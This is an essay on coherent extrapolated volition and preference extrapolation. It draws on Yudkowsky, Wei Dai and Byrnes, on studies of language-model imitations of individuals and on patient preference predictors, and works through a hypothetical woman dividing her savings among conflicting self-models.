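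Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is what people would wish for if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. An AI following CEV would model individual minds in as much detail as it needed. It would estimate, for example, what a person would think after learning new facts, thinking for a year or growing up for another fifty years. It would then act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. Yudkowsky meant CEV only as a starting point. People's extrapolated wishes could include replacing it, so the programmers would not have to get morality right at the first attempt.

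He names three ways in which an extrapolation can become unreliable. The examples about savings are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Yudkowsky's example | With the savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | The result is unpredictable | You have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow | She ends up giving her parents 20 or 50, depending on whom she talks to first |
| Muddle | The wish contradicts itself | You would refuse a banana if you got one and complain if you didn't | She would resent paying her mother's heating bill and be ashamed of not paying it |
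| Distance | The result is hard to explain to your present self | A future self values cheesecake enormously, for reasons you can't grasp | She would one day give everything to a cause she has never heard of |

When the extrapolated result is a short distance from what the person wants now, they would readily agree with it once somebody explained it. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible.

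Yudkowsky thought a machine should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake, that might be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with them. While finishing the essay, he came to see these rules as features of a world people might choose rather than as part of the starting procedure. He still wanted a young system to stop and call a programmer, or shut down, when spread and muddle grew so large that it could only guess. Arbital's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, adds that CEV is too complicated a goal for anyone's first attempt at such a machine.

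### The people we wished we were

Knowing where the diamond is doesn't require Fred to have any view of himself. Becoming more the person he wishes he were does.

Yudkowsky illustrates this clause with Fred, who has decided to kill a man called Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. A machine that could read Fred's mind would find that his real motive is hatred and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. It would also find that Fred thinks hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, and counts this as a medium-distance extrapolation.

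The result depends on what Fred hopes to become. Suppose instead that he admired avengers and saw his pity for Steve as a weakness he would outgrow. Extrapolating that wish would remove the pity and keep the killing, unless new facts or other people changed his mind first. Yudkowsky expects most people to have kinder hopes, but he admits he is relying on intuition, which he calls "worthless reasoning".

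The woman's hopes matter in the same way. The clause moves her towards giving her parents 50 if she aspires to be a more devoted daughter, and towards 20 if she aspires to be more independent. Yudkowsky recognises that someone who hasn't decided what kind of person to be may be unpredictable in hundreds or millions of later choices. He also thinks the clause can reduce uncertainty. For example, a person torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. But the clause helps in this way only when all the people someone might wish to be would make the same choice.

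A person's self-model also affects which desires the machine counts. Yudkowsky wants each person's volition to include only the desires the person would want included, so the machine has to determine whether Fred wants a desire counted before it works out what he wants overall. The smoker who thinks of himself as quitting would leave out his craving, but if he thought of himself as a rebel, he might leave out his fear of illness.

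A perfect brain scan would not settle which desires are a person's own. Byrnes argues in *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* that people disown their urges because of how they picture their own minds. If he is right, the scan would show both an urge and the wish to resist it, and an AI system would have to decide which was the person's own by using either the person's self-model or one it supplied. Arbital acknowledges a similar problem, that extrapolating greater self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

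Participants in the online discussion *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* worry that agreement gets harder the further a machine extrapolates, because people's ideals about who to be vary more than their everyday choices. One suggestion there is to combine people's wishes first and extrapolate afterwards. For a single person, this would mean that a woman decides today how much each of her roles should count, and the machine then adds the facts she lacks. She would recognise the result more easily, but she would have fixed the balance between saving for her pension and supporting her parents before learning what either will need.

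### The part that speaks and the part that steers

In these examples the person knows what they hope to become. The programmer Wei Dai described a harder case in 2009, in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*. Dai offered this toy model as a test for anyone who proposes to extract or extrapolate human preferences.

The imaginary agent has two parts. The "master" stands for the unconscious mind and wants health, sex, status and power. The "slave" stands for the conscious mind and wants pleasure, dislikes pain, and cares about whatever the master makes it care about. The slave controls everything the agent says and does but doesn't know the master exists. The master can influence the slave only by giving it pleasure or pain and rewriting its values.

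Suppose the master makes the slave love number theory because mathematicians gain status. The agent will sincerely say that it loves mathematics for its own sake. If politics later offers more status, the slave may suddenly feel that it should help people instead of wasting time on mathematics, without knowing why its interests changed. The model also explains how someone can sincerely seek power for altruistic reasons and then lose interest in altruism after gaining power.

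Dai considers three ways to extract this agent's preferences:

- **Treat the agent as a whole.** The master's goals are then the real ones, and the love of number theory is only a means to status.
- **Extract the slave's preferences.** The slave is the conscious part and runs the agent's daily life, but its values change with circumstances, so the result depends on the day of the extraction.
- **Find a compromise.** This requires some way to weigh the two parts against each other, and Dai was unsure what would justify it.

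The definition of a reflective value fits the slave's values rather than the master's, because only the slave can endorse anything. A procedure that extracted the master's goals might predict the agent's career very well, but the agent would disown those goals.

The slave might withdraw its endorsement, however, if it learned about the master, as it would under CEV's requirement that people "knew more". In a similar example from Arbital, someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes out of what feels like kindness. They change their mind after a printout of their emotions shows a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes. The number theorist might react differently, because learning that a love of primes began as a bid for status needn't make the primes any less beautiful.

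Extrapolation also requires somebody to decide whether the simulated agent keeps its master. If it does, its values will go on changing to suit the status available in the simulation. If the machine removes the master, the slave keeps whatever values it had at that point. By the time the slave can give an informed opinion, the machine has already started to change it.

Dai did not claim that people have a scheming second agent inside them, and Byrnes's account doesn't need one, since innate drives could affect which goals a person finds attractive without making plans. But a machine would face much the same choice if the woman's concern for her parents had grown partly out of a wish for their approval. It could keep the concern, keep the wish for approval, or show her the connection and see how she responded.

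### Does extrapolation have a definite result?

Byrnes doubts that reflection would lead even one person to a single set of values. In *Valence & Normativity* (2023), he describes someone in an armchair trying to work out what is right. She imagines a child suffering, tells herself to think carefully or to trust her gut more, and wonders what her friends would think if they could read her mind. Each of these thoughts attracts or repels her, some of her preferences conflict, and her brain keeps updating her beliefs and desires as she thinks.

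He contrasts this with mathematics, where the axioms determine what someone can prove, whatever order they work in. In moral reflection, a person who starts to like a way of thinking changes the rules for the rest of her thinking. If the woman decides early on to trust her gut, she may later treat her guilt about her parents as a sign of what she really values, but if she decides to be suspicious of guilt, she may treat it as an error. Byrnes thinks reflection could therefore end in different places, or circle endlessly among unsatisfactory positions.

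He expects different people to reach different conclusions on reflection, even if each person's reflection did lead to a single conclusion. Nearly everyone has the same kinds of innate drives, but some people feel compassion or the desire for admiration much more strongly than others, and many moral questions require people to trade these drives off. He therefore worries that equally plausible ways of specifying CEV would give importantly different results. He has the same worry about a "Long Reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would settle its values, because the outcome could depend on the rules of the debate.

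The starting point for extrapolation is also uncertain. Byrnes suggests that a person's "values", in the everyday sense, are roughly what they say when somebody asks. Someone can count being a good friend among their values and still be a bad friend, although they will then tend to feel guilty, make excuses or avoid the subject. A system that extrapolated from this person's statements would start with a more loyal friend than one that extrapolated from their behaviour.

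Byrnes calls his remarks about CEV low-confidence. He argues from a theory of how the brain works and doesn't show that two detailed versions of CEV would disagree. Still, the experiments that varied the order of the boxcar cases fit his account of path-dependence, at least over a few minutes.

The best reply is that extrapolation can be useful without having a single result. Yudkowsky allowed in 2004 that different starting definitions might lead to different stable endpoints, and he accepted this as long as each led to a good world. An example on Arbital describes people who all want to avoid being turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. A machine should prevent them from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings. If an extrapolation procedure found no agreement even about the paperclips, that would be a reason to suspect the procedure.

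The same page applies this approach to a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent ranking fits these preferences, but a machine could still help in sensible ways. It could offer all three toppings, or find out which one the person would enjoy most. It could just make sure the pizza isn't poisoned and let the person choose. It could also work out what the person would ask for after learning about the inconsistency, and fall back on one of the other methods if the answer depended heavily on how the inconsistency was explained.

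This reply works for the outcomes that matter most to Yudkowsky. Byrnes says his doubts don't weaken his opposition to a future full of torture and slavery. The reply is less helpful to the woman, who never considered spending her savings on anything monstrous. She is asking about choices on which her informed selves may disagree, and she can't leave the money alone the way a machine can leave toppings alone, because any money she doesn't spend stays with her.

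### Language models that imitate individuals

Language models can already imitate particular people, and companies could use these imitations instead of asking the people themselves. No existing system can read a person's mind and simulate how it would change over fifty years.

In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues reported an early large test in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave the transcripts to a language model, and had it answer a long social survey as each person would. The imitations matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if a woman repeats 80% of her answers, an imitation that matches 68% of all her answers scores 68/80, or 85%.

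In 2025, Olivier Toubia and colleagues published *Twin-2K-500*, a collection of answers from more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions. AI imitations built from these answers correctly predicted about 72% of people's answers to held-back questions. People repeated about 82% of their own answers when asked again, so the imitations were about 88% as accurate as people were consistent.

These figures can overstate how well the imitations capture individuals. If 80% of people give the same answer to a question, a system that always predicts that answer will be right 80% of the time without using any information about individuals. A later 2025 study by Tianyi Peng, Toubia and colleagues, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, compared people with their imitations on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The correlation between a person's answer and the imitation's averaged only about 0.2, and the imitations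 varied less than the people did. Detailed personal information helped the system predict who would score higher than whom, but did little to help it predict a given person's exact answer.

Yudkowsky expected individuals to be harder to predict than populations. He imagined a machine that assigns a 99% probability to between 78% and 82% of humanity agreeing to some proposal. The machine could be right about that even if it couldn't confidently predict whether a particular person would agree.

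A more accurate imitation would still not extrapolate what a person would want. These tests all treat people's survey answers as correct, so a perfect imitation would reproduce the values people report, including any influence of the self-model that the survey suggested. When researchers repeat the survey in the same setting two weeks later, that influence may well recur and count as consistency. A company could tell the imitation of the woman to reflect for a simulated year, but it would have no real answer to compare with the result.

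Researchers could start by testing these systems over short periods. They could build an imitation of each participant, have it "reflect" on a decision, and compare its answer with the one the participant gives after a month of thinking. They could also test whether the imitations' answers change as people's do when they answer first as a family member and then as an individual. If a participant's answers differed between the two roles, an imitation that gave the same answer both times might look stable but would miss that difference.

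### Patients who cannot correct the prediction

Doctors sometimes have to decide for a patient who is unconscious and has left no instructions. They usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted, but relatives are often wrong. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, a 2006 review of 16 studies, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler found that people deciding for a patient predicted the patient's preference correctly 68% of the time.

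Annette Rid and Wendler later proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would use surveys to estimate what people of a similar age, sex and background usually want. Critics objected that statistics about other people are a poor way to respect a particular patient's wishes. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. It would adapt a language model to the patient's own emails, social media posts, medical records and past treatment decisions. Earp and colleagues argue that a prediction based on the patient's own words would reflect his values better than a statistical average.

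That seems right, but people write more in some roles than in others. Suppose the unconscious father from the earlier example, whose daughter had to choose his treatment, had written thousands of emails as the owner of a small firm. In them he is brisk, proud and contemptuous of anyone who depends on others. He talked to his wife and daughter in person, which left no record. A system trained on his writing might predict that he would refuse to live with heavy care needs, even though, as a husband and father, he might have accepted them for two more years with his family.

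Unlike the woman with the savings, the father can't tell the system that it has misunderstood him, and his daughter may find it hard to argue with a system that sounds like him. His doctors could at least test how much the prediction depends on its sources by running it once without the work emails and once without the family letters. If the recommended treatment stays the same, they have less reason to worry about which self-model the system has picked up. If it changes, they shouldn't present any of the results as what he wanted.

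Dementia raises the question of which point in a person's life to extrapolate from. Yudkowsky gives a related reason for not basing coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) on each individual separately. A machine that extrapolated only from the present mind of someone with Alzheimer's disease might find no wish for what most of us would call rescue. Extrapolating from the person ten years earlier could produce that wish, but it would give authority to someone whose concerns the patient may no longer share. More data can't settle whether doctors should follow the wishes of the earlier person or the present patient.

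Correcting such a system is most useful before anyone needs it. A healthy man could read its predictions, see how they change when he answers as a father or as the owner of a firm, and record which role should count for which kind of decision. The record would still reflect how he saw himself when he made it, so he should repeat the exercise every few years.

### Adding up the self-models

Suppose a system predicts the woman's three divisions correctly and believes that all three would survive ideal reflection, as the argument from self-models suggests they might. It could combine them by averaging. If *xᵢ* is the amount that self-model *i* gives to some purpose and *wᵢ* is the weight on that self-model, the average is

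w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, where the weights add up to 1.

If the system weights her self-models equally, it gives (70 + 50 + 40)/3, or about 53 units, to her old age, 30 to her parents and about 17 to the charity. It could instead start from the common part, the minimum she gives to each purpose under any self-model. That is 40 for her old age, 20 for her parents and 10 for the charity, which leaves 30 units contested.

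The table shows what happens when the list of self-models also includes a churchgoer (30/20/50) and the nun with no possessions, who gives everything to charity (0/0/100).

| Self-models on the list | Equal average | Common part | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting individual, changing person, daughter | 53/30/17 | 40/20/10 | 30 |
| The same, with the daughter counted twice | 50/35/15 | 40/20/10 | 30 |
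| The original three and a churchgoer | 47.5/27.5/25 | 30/20/10 | 40 |
| The original three, a churchgoer and a nun | 38/22/40 | 0/0/10 | 90 |

A designer could count the daughter twice without meaning to, by listing "daughter" and "member of a family" as separate self-models when the woman gives the same answer under both. Her parents would then gain five units only because of how the designer wrote the list. The system could merge self-models that lead to the same answer, but it would still count both if her answers differed slightly.

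Averaging requires weights, and equal weights are also a choice. The system could weight each self-model by how often she uses it, which would favour her role at work. It could also weight them by how strongly she identifies with each, or by how much each decision affects other people. A commenter on Arbital makes a similar point about weighing the wishes of different people. One person would give an equal vote to everyone now alive, another would give more to those who already have influence, and a third would include everyone who has ever lived. None of these options is so clearly right that it rules out the others.

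The woman may not want a compromise under any of her self-models. Arbital describes two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Both would be unhappy if someone programmed an AI with a figure in between, but they can agree to let the AI find the answer by experiment. No experiment would show the woman how much being a daughter should count, and an average of 53/30/17 is the wrong division under all three of her self-models.

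The common part needs no weights, and counting the daughter twice doesn't affect it. One weakness is that adding a self-model can shrink the common part but never enlarge it, because a new entry can't raise the smallest amount in a column. A self-model the woman can barely imagine also counts as much as one she has lived with for forty years.

A system could exclude the nun as too far-fetched. That is easy to justify if the person is a contented atheist. But if she spent a year in a convent at twenty and still thinks about it, excluding the nun amounts to deciding that this part of her life shouldn't affect her savings. Choosing which self-models to include is therefore also a value judgement, even when the calculation uses no weights.

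The result also depends on how the system groups her purposes. If it treats her old age and her parents as one purpose, "family", the original three divisions give that purpose 90, 70 and 90 units. The common part is then 70 for family and 10 for charity, so 80 units are settled rather than 70. The extra 10 units come from the broader category, which no longer counts some of the disagreement, and not from any change in the woman.

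### What to do with the contested part

The woman can commit the 70 units of the common part now if she accepts the list. A system has several options for the other 30.

| Policy | With the woman's savings | With the unconscious father | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the person | She divides the 30 after seeing all three divisions | Works only if somebody asked him in advance | The answer depends on the self-model in use that day |
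| Keep options open | She puts the 30 somewhere she can still use it for any purpose | Doctors begin a treatment they can stop later | Waiting can hurt whoever needs help now |
| Defer to someone else | She lets her sister decide | The relative he named decides | The other person may follow their own values |
| Choose one self-model openly | The system divides the 30 as a daughter would, and says so | The system predicts what he would want as a father, and says so | People often accept a default without thinking about it |

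Yudkowsky favours keeping options open where humanity's future depends on decisions that people have not yet made. With the woman's savings, keeping options open isn't quite neutral. If she leaves the 30 units in her own account, she is holding 70 for herself and giving 20 to her parents and 10 to the charity, which is exactly what she would do as a lasting individual. If her father is eighty-four and she waits several years, he could die before she decides. She can reduce this bias by putting the 30 in a separate account and setting a deadline, perhaps six months away, for dividing it.

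Deferring makes more sense for the father, who can't decide for himself and may have chosen his daughter to decide for him. For the woman, it mostly passes the problem to her sister, who also has to rely on some idea of who the woman is. But some people would rather trust a sister's judgement than their own, and that preference deserves respect too.

When someone has to act for a person and can't ask what that person wants, the best policy is for the AI system to choose one self-model and state which one it used. This is much better than choosing one without saying so, as a system trained on work emails would. A doctor who reads "this prediction treats him mainly as the owner of a firm" knows what to ask the patient's family about. If the patient is able to answer, though, the prediction is a poor substitute for asking him.

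Yudkowsky would let the woman decide, at least if her helper were human. He thinks people helping a friend shouldn't extrapolate beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people predict badly and are too fond of interfering for others' own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. He makes an exception for very powerful machines, since a genie that explained why a wish was fatal and then granted it anyway would hardly be helping. A savings assistant is much closer to a human helper than to a genie. It can tell the woman that it expects her to regret giving her parents only 20, but if she listens and still wants to give 20, it should make the payment.

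He also thinks people should not make a habit of asking their extrapolated selves for answers, because an extrapolated self can only continue the thinking a person already does. If the woman stopped working out what she owed her parents and consulted the prediction instead, the system would eventually be extrapolating from someone whose only method was to ask it.
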